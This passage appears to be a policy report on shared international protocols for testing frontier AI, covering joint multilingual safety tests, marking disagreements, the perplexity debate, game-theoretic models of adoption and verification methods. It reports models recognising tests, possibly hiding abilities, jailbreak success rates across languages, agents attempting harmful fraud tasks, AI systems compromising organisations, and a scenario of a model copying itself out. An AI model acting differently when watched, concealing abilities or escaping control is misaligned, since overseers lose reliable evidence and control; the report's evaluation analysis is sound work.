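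**Tools and budget.** Removing one of the agents' programming tools or rewording the instructions had no significant effect. Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. These findings are reassuring only for fairly weak models, and Seah and colleagues warn that a more capable model might make better use of a higher token limit.

The effect of temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, was less predictable. Raising it lowered Model E's score but barely affected Model F's (the report's closing list of findings swaps the two models), probably because Model F had two other settings that limited randomness. Two institutes could therefore be running different tests even if they agree on a temperature.

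Broken test environments are another source of error. On Intercode, signs of technical faults such as missing files or failed connections appeared in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The instructions for one task gave the wrong name for a file, which alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. The models could still have solved such tasks another way, but an institute with a faulty set-up will tend to underestimate a model's abilities. In a test of dangerous abilities, this makes the model seem safer than it is.

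When a model is tested with its safeguards on, the score doesn't distinguish a refusal to write an attack from an inability to write one. A government worried about stolen or openly published weights should want the result with safeguards off, since an attacker would remove them. A government deciding whether the public may use a chatbot also needs the result with them on. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a July 2026 guide to good practice from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that evaluators record which setting they chose and why, along with any attempts to get round the safeguards. A threshold would have to prescribe whether safeguards are on or off.

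The second exercise, reported in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), tested two models in English and nine other languages. It used 699 English prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions. Members translated the prompts, in full or in part, into the other languages: Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's. The models did slightly worse in most of these languages than in English, by up to about 10 to 15%.

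Some individual gaps are much larger than those averages. When the Japanese institute tried to trick one model into breaking its instructions, it succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. A government that tested such a model only in English would badly underestimate how easily its citizens could misuse it in their own language.

Translation can also change the test. An English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word that merely means "copy", a more innocent request. Canada's Cantonese reviewers found that a question about violating the copyright of T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested anything, because the copyright had expired under Canadian law. Vij and colleagues recommend rewriting prompts for each culture, but the more the wording changes, the harder it is to say that two countries ran the same test.

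An agent may score well on a safety test in another language only because it is less capable in that language. In some of the third exercise's tests, agents looked safer in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team found that the agents were often trying to carry out the harmful instruction but could not operate the translated tools. The team expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

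Checking thousands of answers by hand is slow, so institutes often use a second AI model to mark them. In the second exercise, the model's marks differed from the human reviewers' on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. The rate was highest in Japanese, at 18.9%. A common cause was that the marking model tended to rate answers as acceptable when they opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information.

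Whether a model passes a safety threshold can depend on who or what marks its answers. Japanese reviewers and the marking model assessed the same 400 answers from one tested model. The reviewers rated 81 of them unacceptable (about 20%), and the marking model 41 (about 10%). If the limit had been 15% unacceptable answers, the tested model would have failed with the human markers and passed with the automatic one.

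In the third exercise, the verdicts of two marking models differed from human verdicts on 15% to 41% of the agents' results, depending on the language. Agents are harder to mark because the marker has to follow a series of actions and decide whether a half-finished fraud counts. The second exercise may have understated the disagreement between automatic and human verdicts, since its human reviewers could see the automatic verdict before giving their own.

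Human reviewers also disagree with each other. Four Korean reviewers differed significantly on several answers, and the same reviewer sometimes changed their mind on a second reading. In one case, French and English reviewers read similar accounts of how to disable copyright protection, and only the French reviewer thought them detailed enough to act on. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) calls for more detailed marking rules, set before testing begins. These would help with borderline answers but cannot resolve differences between national laws.

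Test results also depend on how much access an institute has to the model. An institute that has the weights can remove the model's safeguards and retrain it, while one that can only send questions through the developer's public service sees what the filters let through. Even two paying customers may not get exactly the same model, because hosting companies sometimes limit how much text it can read at once or compress its weights to save money. The joint exercises reveal little about this problem, since only one of the main models tested had closed weights. Every institute could download the same files for the others, which no institute can do for an unreleased model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

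### What the members have agreed

The San Diego meeting produced eight points of agreement, which the members published in February 2026. According to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it and describe their methods fully enough for others to repeat it. They should set up each test to suit its purpose, whether that is to find a model's best performance or its ordinary behaviour. They should check the quality of their results, for instance by reading transcripts, and state how uncertain the results are. The members also want evaluators to report each test separately, put the main findings in plain language, and consider different languages and cultures.

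The eight points are hard to object to, which is probably why ten governments could agree on them. They make it easier to find out why results differ, but they do not prevent the differences. The two institutes in the hacking example could follow all eight points and still report 8% and 57%.

The members left five questions open:

- whether a test should rest on a "risk model", meaning an account of how the measured ability could lead to real harm;
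- what to prioritise when money, staff and time are short;
- which methods and results to share, and which to withhold;
- how flexible a standard report form should be;
- how to test a whole AI system, with its tools and filters, as opposed to the model alone.

By July 2026, when the members met again in Seoul, three institutes had published papers on three of these. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the papers. France advised starting with light tests and going deeper if a signal appears. Singapore wrote about testing whole systems. Canada argued for as much openness as possible, except about material that could help an attacker, such as biological or hacking datasets.

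A shared protocol still needs risk models and report forms. Governments have no principled way to choose 20% over 10% or 40% without a risk model. If the report form isn't fairly rigid, a foreign regulator may find that a report omits the number of attempts or the state of the safeguards.

The July guide for evaluators is the most practical thing the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has produced. It separates how a model produces answers from how evaluators mark them. The marking should always be the same for the results to be comparable. The prompts and settings may differ, because a prompt that suits one model can make another look weaker than it is. The guide builds on a draft from NIST, so American methods have shaped the common approach even while the US federal government keeps its own cyber benchmark classified.

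This exception makes sense, but it gives evaluators a lot of freedom, so the guide includes a safeguard against misuse. As a rule of thumb, evaluators should adjust their prompts on 70–80% of the questions and take the final score only from the remaining 20–30%, which they have not looked at while adjusting. Otherwise they may tune the set-up to the particular questions and overstate what the model can do. They should also keep full logs, run each question several times, and check automatic marking against human judgement on a sample.

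The guide says evaluators should choose a method that fits the purpose and report it, but it does not say how many attempts to allow. The two institutes in the example could therefore still disagree, but a regulator reading both reports could see why.

The guide's narrow scope is a bigger limitation for safety purposes. It covers tests that a computer can mark, mostly of what a model can do. It leaves out red-teaming, most of the special problems of testing agents, and how a model tends to behave. It also leaves out uplift studies, which would give the most direct evidence on whether a model could help a novice make a weapon. It does not cover how to interpret results either, so governments cannot take a threshold from it.

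The guide may still gain some legal weight in Europe. The EU's Code of Practice requires evaluations to be reproducible and to measure what they are meant to measure, and a developer could reasonably cite the Network's guide to explain how it met that requirement. The members plan to address AI agents next. The signatories of the Paris Call, who promised a common evaluation framework in November, would save time by starting from this work.

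### Models that recognise a test

Two institutes could use identical settings and still get different results if the model recognises one institute's test more easily than the other's. Seah and colleagues saw signs of models recognising tests in their fraud tasks. One agent, told to invent an identity and apply for an American social security number, did so and then remarked that people should use "such simulations responsibly and ethically". In English alone, the testers found at least two such cases for one model and five for the other. The tests' crude imitations of real tools explain many of these cases, but not all.

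In this example, the model may have behaved worse because it treated the situation as unreal. A regulator would worry more about a model that behaves well during testing and worse afterwards.

A hypothetical example shows how a model's ability to recognise tests could distort comparisons between countries. Suppose a model breaks its instructions in 5% of tasks it takes to be real and 1% of tasks it recognises as tests. One country's institute uses an unrealistic test environment, which the model recognises 90% of the time, and records a rate of 1.4%. Another country's institute uses a realistic environment, which the model recognises 20% of the time, and records 4.2%. If both countries set the limit at 3%, the model passes in the first and fails in the second. A developer that could choose where to have its model tested would therefore have reason to choose the less realistic test.

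Evaluators can look for remarks like the one about simulations and report how common they are, as the Network's guide recommends. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and nobody yet has a reliable way to measure that. More realistic tests would help, but they are expensive, and an institute can't realistically test an agent on a real bank's systems. For now, a low rate of bad behaviour in a test seems weaker evidence than a high score for a dangerous ability. A model can hide an ability, but it probably couldn't fake one unless it found the answers online or exploited a flaw in the marking. Testers can check the transcripts for both.

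### A dispute over what to measure

All of this assumes that governments have decided which ability they care about. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a much more general measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. He published OpenAI's own figures as a first step, although they help competitors see where the company stands.

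Perplexity is calculated from the probabilities that a model gives to the words that actually come next in a text. Suppose a model gives the next three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse, 4, so on average the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers more often use its logarithm, which they call loss.

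Pachocki reasons that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict an enormous body of text, and that the techniques developers add later mostly put this intelligence to use. If so, one number would track progress better than dozens of separate tests. A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

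Perplexity would avoid several of the problems that the Network found. Testers would not have to agree on which tools a model can use or how many attempts it gets, or grade its answers, and the calculation is the same in every country. They would still need to use the same text, keep it out of the training data, and calculate the score per character or byte, because developers divide words into different pieces.

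On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the proposal, publishes Anthropic's own curve and offers to work on shared measures. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training, but he considers it inadequate as the basis for a limit. He says it misses much of what makes a model capable because it ignores reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training. He also says that loss is easy to game and that a cap on it would push developers to do more reinforcement learning.

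Some evidence suggests that a cap on perplexity would miss much of the progress in models' abilities. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open-weight models with the same perplexity. Their scores on a combined index of abilities still rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies, a complete freeze on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result would apply neatly to them, and a freeze would give companies a strong reason to work harder on the methods it didn't restrict, so the true effect could well be smaller.

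The two companies disagree less than this might suggest. Pachocki's proposal, as Kaplan describes it, already combines loss with other measurements. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026), a blog post by an outside commentator, supports it as one good measure among several. Kaplan's objections still seem right, because even a perfect measure of general ability would not show whether a model could help somebody make a pathogen. Two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in that ability if the developer of one had removed the dangerous material from its training data.

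Perplexity might work better in a shared protocol as a trigger for testing. Under existing laws, whether a model is examined depends on the computing power used to train it, whereas perplexity measures the model itself. A government could require the full set of safety tests whenever a model predicted an agreed text well enough for its perplexity to fall below a stated level. To check the figure, though, the government's institute would need the model as it was before post-training, which developers of closed models rarely show to outsiders. The government would also need a second trigger for models that gain most of their ability from post-training.

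## Why governments join or refuse a shared protocol

Even a perfectly comparable test is of little use to a government that does not want to be bound by the result. The usual argument for being bound is that harms from advanced AI cross borders, while safeguards burden the countries that impose them and other countries gain by not imposing them. By this reasoning, each country does too little when acting alone, and an agreement leaves all of them better off.

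### The argument for joining

In the summer of 2026, AI systems harmed several organisations that had no part in developing them. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* recounts that, in the same month as the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic's models compromised three other organisations. Google's Gemini and the Chinese developer Moonshot's Kimi K3 later went beyond what their testers had intended.

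Domestic law alone will probably protect foreigners too little. A sceptic could argue that good domestic law is enough, since Hugging Face is itself an American company and a government that restrains its developers for its own citizens' sake protects foreigners too. But suppose a safeguard costs a country 10 and prevents harm worth 6 at home and 12 abroad. The total benefit exceeds the cost, but a government that counts only harm to its own citizens will not adopt it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes the same gap between companies. Each bears only part of the danger that its speed adds, so it develops faster than the companies would choose to if they decided together.

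It is less clear that safeguards put a developer at much of a disadvantage. Customers prefer reliable models, and a few weeks of testing is a small delay for a developer that is well ahead. A leader might even be able to pause development for a while without losing its lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a country that is six months behind and initially gets about four-fifths of its progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader stopped altogether, the follower would need twelve months to catch up, because it has less to copy as the gap closes.

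These numbers come from a scenario, not from measurements of real countries, and they depend heavily on its assumptions. In the scenario, a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. How much a safeguard threatens the leader's position therefore depends on how close the nearest rival is and how long the safeguard takes. A protocol that requires only tests before release would put little of the lead at risk, while a long pause would put much more of it at risk.

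The third step assumes that a rival would take advantage of another country's restraint. A country that is far behind may not, since a dangerous AI system could harm it as much as anyone and still leave it behind. In the strategic model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up, provided that the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. This finding gives limited reassurance about the United States and China because their rivalry is more than moderate.

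People may also take more risks when they are behind, whatever their interests are. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) paired volunteers in a simple race. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The unsafe choice also paid more immediately, but it raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied. Players were no more cautious when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, contrary to the study's prediction. They did seem to respond to the other player. The 338 people in the main analysis were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and they tended to choose it more when they were behind.

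The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original hypotheses had failed, and the players were not running countries, so the evidence is suggestive at best. Still, the patterns fit a warning in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they considered falling behind a rival unacceptable.

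An agreement leaves everyone better off only if the danger is large enough. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out how large it must be. In their model, two companies choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady pace. Once the leading company gets ahead of safety research, both face the risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome. If it is high, constant racing is not stable, because the leader does better by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't. If the risk is intermediate, each company holds back if it expects the other to hold back, and races if it expects the other to race.

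Even a small gain can be enough to make a leader race. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples from the middle range, a leader with a racing rival earns about 1.5% less by slowing down until the rival catches up, and then racing too, than by racing throughout. They wrote about companies but think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

Anyone who thinks the risks of AI are small therefore has no reason to sign, and can refuse without being short-sighted or selfish. Nobody can yet measure the risks well enough to settle whether that view is right. Fudenberg and Koh also mention critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. High thresholds would partly address this concern by exempting most newcomers, but not one that was about to overtake the established companies.

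### A game with two countries

The middle case can be modeled as a simple game in which two countries decide at the same time whether to adopt a protocol. The numbers show how well each country does, with country A's result first.

| | B adopts | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A refuses | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Let p be the probability, in A's view, that B will adopt. Adopting gives A an average of 4p, since it gets 4 if B adopts and nothing otherwise. Refusing gives an average of 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Adopting is better when 4p > 2 + p, which means p > 2/3. At even odds (p = 1/2), A would average 2 from adopting and 2.5 from refusing, so it would refuse, even though it would most like both to adopt.

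Game theorists use the term "stag hunt" for a situation in which neither country wants to cheat on a shared protocol, but each is unsure whether the other will adopt it. Anything that makes one country's adoption more believable, such as a domestic law it has already passed, can be enough to persuade the other to join.

Suppose the reward for refusing alone rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because the refuser's companies would win customers from the adopter's slower ones. Refusing then gives 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. Adopting would be better only if p were greater than 2, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1. A gains by refusing whatever B does, because it gets 5 instead of 4 if B adopts and 2 instead of 0 if B refuses. B is in the same position, so both refuse and get 2 when they could have had 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not help, because A would still get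 more by refusing even if it were certain that B would adopt.

A penalty can change that. If a country that adopts the protocol restricts market access for companies from a country that refuses, and this lowers the refuser's payoff by 2, then refusing alone is worth 3 again, as in the first table. A would still need to be more than two-thirds confident that B will adopt before adopting itself. The result is much better if third countries impose the penalty on every refuser. Refusing would then be worth 3 if the other country adopts and 0 if it does not, so adopting would be the better choice for A as long as there is any chance that B will adopt too.

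Members of the Montreal Protocol set a precedent by restricting trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside it. Gan cites the economist Scott Barrett's argument that environmental treaties work when their terms make it in each country's own interest to join and comply. With AI, the force of a threat to restrict trade depends largely on who makes it. Leading American developers do not generally sell their models in China, so China has little market access to withdraw. The EU has more, but a government that threatens to do without the best models may not be believed, because its own companies would suffer too.

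Reducing the disadvantage of adopting alone would also help. If a lone adopter got 1 instead of 0 in the first table, A would do better by adopting whenever it thought B was more likely than not to adopt. This is one reason to keep the early versions of a protocol undemanding.

Gan's two-country model lets governments watch each other and respond, as they can in reality, instead of making a single simultaneous choice. A country that holds back alone is still vulnerable, and both still do better if both hold back, but both racing also remains a stable outcome. Cooperation can hold only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. With Gan's illustrative numbers, doubling the cost of monitoring would rule out an agreement from the start.

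### When knowing a rival's progress is dangerous

Most proposed protocols include some information sharing as a way to build confidence, but an early model of an AI race suggests that sharing can backfire. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins, so caution lowers a team's chance of winning.

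The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success somewhere in between, or at 0 if the teams are so hostile that they consider losing as bad as a disaster.

For two such enemies and a µ of 2, the formulas give the following risks of disaster:

| What the teams know | Risk of disaster |
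|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0 |
| Only their own capability | 1 in 3 |
| Both capabilities | 5 in 12, or about 42% |

For teams that know nothing, cutting safety a little raises the chance of winning too little to justify the added risk. Teams that know everything can see when the race is close. A team that is ahead by 0.3 knows that its rival would drop every precaution to overtake it, so the highest safety level at which it can still win is 0.3. At that level, it causes a disaster 70% of the time. A team with a lead of 1 or more could be perfectly safe and still win.

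Less hostility between teams lowers the risk. If each team valued a rival's success half as much as its own, the risk with full information would fall from 42% to 23%. Armstrong and colleagues also found an exception to their result about information. When hostility is low and cutting corners brings a large advantage, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. They also noted that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

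Later models have weakened the finding. In the original model, the highest score always wins, but Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add an element of luck. They find that public knowledge of capabilities is less risky than private knowledge unless small leads are very likely to decide the race. When capabilities are public, states that discover they are far apart compete less, and this usually outweighs the greater recklessness of states that discover they are close.

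Fudenberg and Koh favor openness more strongly. In their model, companies can respond to each other over time. A company that can hide a new capability for longer builds a bigger lead before its rival reacts, so it gains more by breaking a truce. In the middle range of risk, a long enough delay can make a truce impossible to sustain.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks. In the 2013 model, teams cannot make deals, so they use information only to judge how hard they have to race. In Fudenberg and Koh, each side can also use it to respond to a breach. A protocol that only published a ranking of developers could plausibly do harm. Reporting whether an AI model has crossed a threshold, and requiring action on the result, would be safer.

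Gan's paper on companies considers a more radical kind of openness, in which every company publishes its discoveries immediately. No company could then get ahead, and the companies in the model slow to the pace they would have agreed on. Real companies publish late and withhold a lot, and foreign rivals read what they publish.

### Plans for the day a safeguard fails

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) applies similar reasoning to responding to a disaster rather than preventing one. Companies' safety frameworks say little about how a company would work with others if its precautions failed. Mengesha thinks this neglect is predictable because readiness benefits everybody, while the costs fall on whoever slows development or pays for standby capacity, so each company waits for the others. Vagueness also helps a company, because spelling out what it would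 do leaves it less room to bargain with regulators and competitors.

Uncertainty about where the danger begins makes cooperation harder. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate change, in which players had to contribute enough between them to avoid a catastrophe. When they did not know where the threshold lay, contributions collapsed, even among players who understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate. Governments negotiating over AI face a similar problem, since nobody knows how capable a model must be to cause a catastrophe. An agreed threshold may therefore be useful even if it is somewhat arbitrary, because it gives every government the same limit to observe.

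Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would maintain a set of scenarios, and AI developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would file plans for responding to each. One scenario might be a model that copies itself out of a company but fails to improve itself, leaving it unclear how serious the situation is. The plans would state what triggers a response and what resources would support it, and the authority would check them for gaps and conflicts. Participants could also put up a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act.

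In the stag hunt, filing such plans could be enough, because it raises each side's confidence that the other will cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side still has reason to break its plan, so changing the outcome takes something like the bond. Mengesha concedes that some organisations might file plans they cannot or do not intend to carry out.

Mengesha also considers a global agreement unrealistic for now, and would start with national registries or arrangements between allies, using compatible procedures that could be linked later. That order is sensible, but a registry is much less useful if it leaves out the companies that train frontier models. A country with no such companies would need to persuade foreign ones to file with its registry.

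### The American objection

President Trump thinks shared rules threaten the United States more than AI does. On 19 November 2026, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, he told other leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He then said his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI", as Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports. SI, short for superintelligence, is his administration's preferred term for AI.

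A country that believes it is winning the AI race has more reason than most to distrust rules that bind everyone equally. Trump has repeatedly warned that international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China. In an earlier social media post, he declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and argued that his leadership and existing regulatory powers kept the country safe enough from the dangers, according to the German Marshall Fund. Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen he also expressed pride that the United States leads the world in AI.

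IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) notes that the reported remarks did not announce a new policy. They also do not amount to a rejection of all safeguards. The administration has its own pre-release review, and on 29 September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta) signed the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord commits them to four layers of safety controls and to audits, but it has no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop AI.

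Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much from going faster. In Gan's model, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, but would take 69 months under a common rule. The model assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Requiring every company to use a quarter of its computing power for safety would cut this to about 54%, and the common rule would cut it to about 4%. These figures will not persuade anyone who starts from a much lower risk, as a president who calls AI "almost completely good" presumably does.

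If the risk is low, Trump's position is reasonable, and Fudenberg and Koh's model supports it. His position is harder to defend at middling levels of risk, where both countries would be better off if both held back, but each one's refusal gives the other a reason to refuse. His wording rules out any shared regulation, but his reasoning is mainly an argument against a global regulator or identical rules, and much less against interoperability, which would let each government keep its own thresholds. China's president, Xi Jinping, called in Shenzhen for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026), so the two governments have something to discuss in their own talks.

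### Countries without frontier developers

Developing countries worry less about the safeguards than about who chooses them. The G7, a group of rich democracies, published the Hiroshima code. The Network of national testing institutes has one African member, Kenya, and none from Latin America or South Asia. A government that joins later inherits thresholds based on other countries' concerns, and perhaps tests that nobody has tried in its languages. It may also lose access to open-weight models if the protocol restricts them.

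Countries without frontier AI companies do not fit the two-country game well. They have little to gain from refusing, because they have no such companies to favour, and little bargaining power, because the countries that do have them can go ahead alone. Some, such as Kenya and South Africa, still backed the Call for Control. But governments' preference for capacity-building in the UN's consultations suggests that many want to know how an agreement would help them before they consider its restrictions.

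One way to persuade governments to join is to offer them something in return. *The IAEA Solution* describes a deal in which a country that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries with it. Both keep to the deal because both gain. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty has a similar bargain, since countries that renounce the bomb keep their right to civilian nuclear technology. For AI, the offer might be computing power or training for the staff of a new national institute. Richer countries could also offer a vote on the tests, which would cost them less money but require them to give up more control.

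China is making offers of its own. The chair's statement from the July 2026 World AI Conference recorded an agreement to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai (*Who Does Withholding Delay?*, 2026). At APEC, Xi promised $20 million for cooperation in areas including digital technology, according to IANS. Governments that feel shut out of the Western-led groups may well prefer to join a new body at the start.

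### Calls for a moratorium

Other critics think protocols require too little. More than 60 civil society organisations and experts have called for a global moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. The general argument for stopping development is that a protocol permits any model that passes its tests. Tests miss some dangers, some models can detect when they are being tested, and companies mostly choose their own thresholds. If nobody can tell whether a model is safe, a procedure for approving models may do little more than reassure people.

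A moratorium is much harder to agree on. Every country gives up more by joining, and a country that stayed out alone would gain more, so the game moves closer to one in which refusing is always the better choice. A pause also becomes harder to sustain the longer it lasts. Computing power keeps growing, so a country that secretly resumed development would need less time to reach the level at which development was frozen, and the others would have less time to respond. In Gan's main example, voluntary cooperation is sustainable for about 19 months. Verified safety research by both sides would extend this to about 25 months, and halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to about 32. The AI Futures Project plan that Gan set out to test includes a five-year pause.

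*The Closing Window* (2026) is more cautious. It proposes that governments prepare for a halt now without starting one, by tracking AI hardware and learning more about what models can do. The United States and China would exchange information, such as the locations of their major data centres. The proposal has some support among researchers. Fudenberg and Koh mention an open letter in which over 1,300 computer scientists asked Washington to back international work on ways of slowing frontier AI.

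Those preparations overlap a lot with a safety protocol, since both depend on governments knowing what developers are doing. Someone who wants a moratorium therefore has a reason to support a protocol too, unless they expect that signing one would reduce the pressure on governments to do more. That concern is reasonable, given how little the texts of 2026 require of the governments that signed them.

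## Checking that countries keep to a shared protocol

A government that signs a protocol will want to know whether the other signatories are keeping to it. Verification means checking this rather than trusting them. It is separate from enforcement, since inspectors can find a breach but others have to decide how to respond.

Inspectors have three things to check. The developer must have run the required test on the model it actually uses. The required safeguard must be in place and stay in place, because a developer could switch off a filter the day after an inspector leaves. There must also be no undeclared models. These are by far the hardest to check for because they could be anywhere, while inspectors know where to look for a test or a safeguard.

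In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) similarly divide uses of AI chips into declared and undeclared. They point out that a system of checks is about as strong as its weakest part, because a country that cheats will choose the method least likely to be discovered. Careful testing of declared models therefore does little good if a government can train another model in secret.

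### From published reports to devices on chips

The least intrusive method is to read what companies publish about their tests and compare it with how their products behave. Companies disclose only the secrets they choose to, but their reports can be incomplete or false. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, Britain and the United States all lacked an independent technical way to check the computing power that developers report. Testing the public product does not fill this gap, because it reveals nothing about models that a company uses only internally, and a dishonest company might recognise the tester and supply a safer model.

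Whistleblowers could reveal a skipped test, a disabled safeguard or a secret model. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see what their company has declared, so that they can spot a lie, and having inspectors meet staff regularly. If everyone meets an inspector, a meeting does not suggest that someone is a whistleblower. Financial rewards also help, and Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which offers whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them over $2 billion since 2010.

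Governments could set up a whistleblowing scheme for AI quickly, but its success would depend on how many people know about a breach. OpenAI credited 287 of its people for GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 for Gemini. It would be hard to keep that many people quiet. But a government could hide a breach by using a small, vetted team, and fewer people will need to know as AI takes over more of the research. Whistleblowers can also reveal trade secrets, so a scheme would have to limit them to reporting breaches.

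Outside evaluators can run the tests, as national institutes already do where companies agree to it. They have to confirm that the model they test is the one the company uses, which is difficult if the company will not let them see the weights. A chip feature called Confidential Computing may help, because it runs only a program that both sides have approved and hides each side's data from the other. The UK AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software. But in April 2026, Ansari reported that versions for AI chips could not yet handle work spread across several chips, which the largest models require. Intel also reported that researchers had found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and its rival AMD's versions of this and related security features.

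Evaluators will miss undeclared models and any changes the developer makes after the evaluators leave. For safeguards, governments could copy the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

Data-centre operators already record who used which chips and for how long, for billing. Inspectors could search these records for undeclared training. They would learn about customers and commercial plans, but not what is in a model. In one set of tests, software using measurements such as power use and network traffic recognised AI training 95% of the time, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the training.

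Inspectors who visit a data centre can count the chips, look for hidden rooms and install cameras that show signs of tampering. This needs no new technology, and Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that such access can often substitute for technical methods that are not ready. But inspectors cannot tell by looking at a chip whether it is training a model or answering a customer's question. They may also see equipment and layouts that the operator wants to keep secret.

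Inspectors also need to arrive at short notice, before an operator can move anything. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which has no right to refuse. According to Scher, no government has ever demanded one. The possibility of an inspection may deter cheating, or governments may find demanding one too provocative.

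Devices on or next to the chips are the most intrusive method in principle, though some reveal very little. For example, a chip can prove roughly where it is by answering a coded message from a server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so if the answer comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. This reveals only the chip's approximate location. However, someone who extracted the chip's secret key could defeat the check by having another machine answer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes this technique as novel but not invasive, whereas it classes on-site inspection as established and invasive.

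The US Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require a way of tracking exported AI chips. The chip industry's association called the requirements "potentially infeasible", but a congressman who supports the bill said Nvidia had privately told him it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The bill would also accept inspections as a way of tracking. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a self-described non-expert, Rehman (2026) fairly objects that the bill requires only "periodic" inspections, which might give smugglers time to move the chips.

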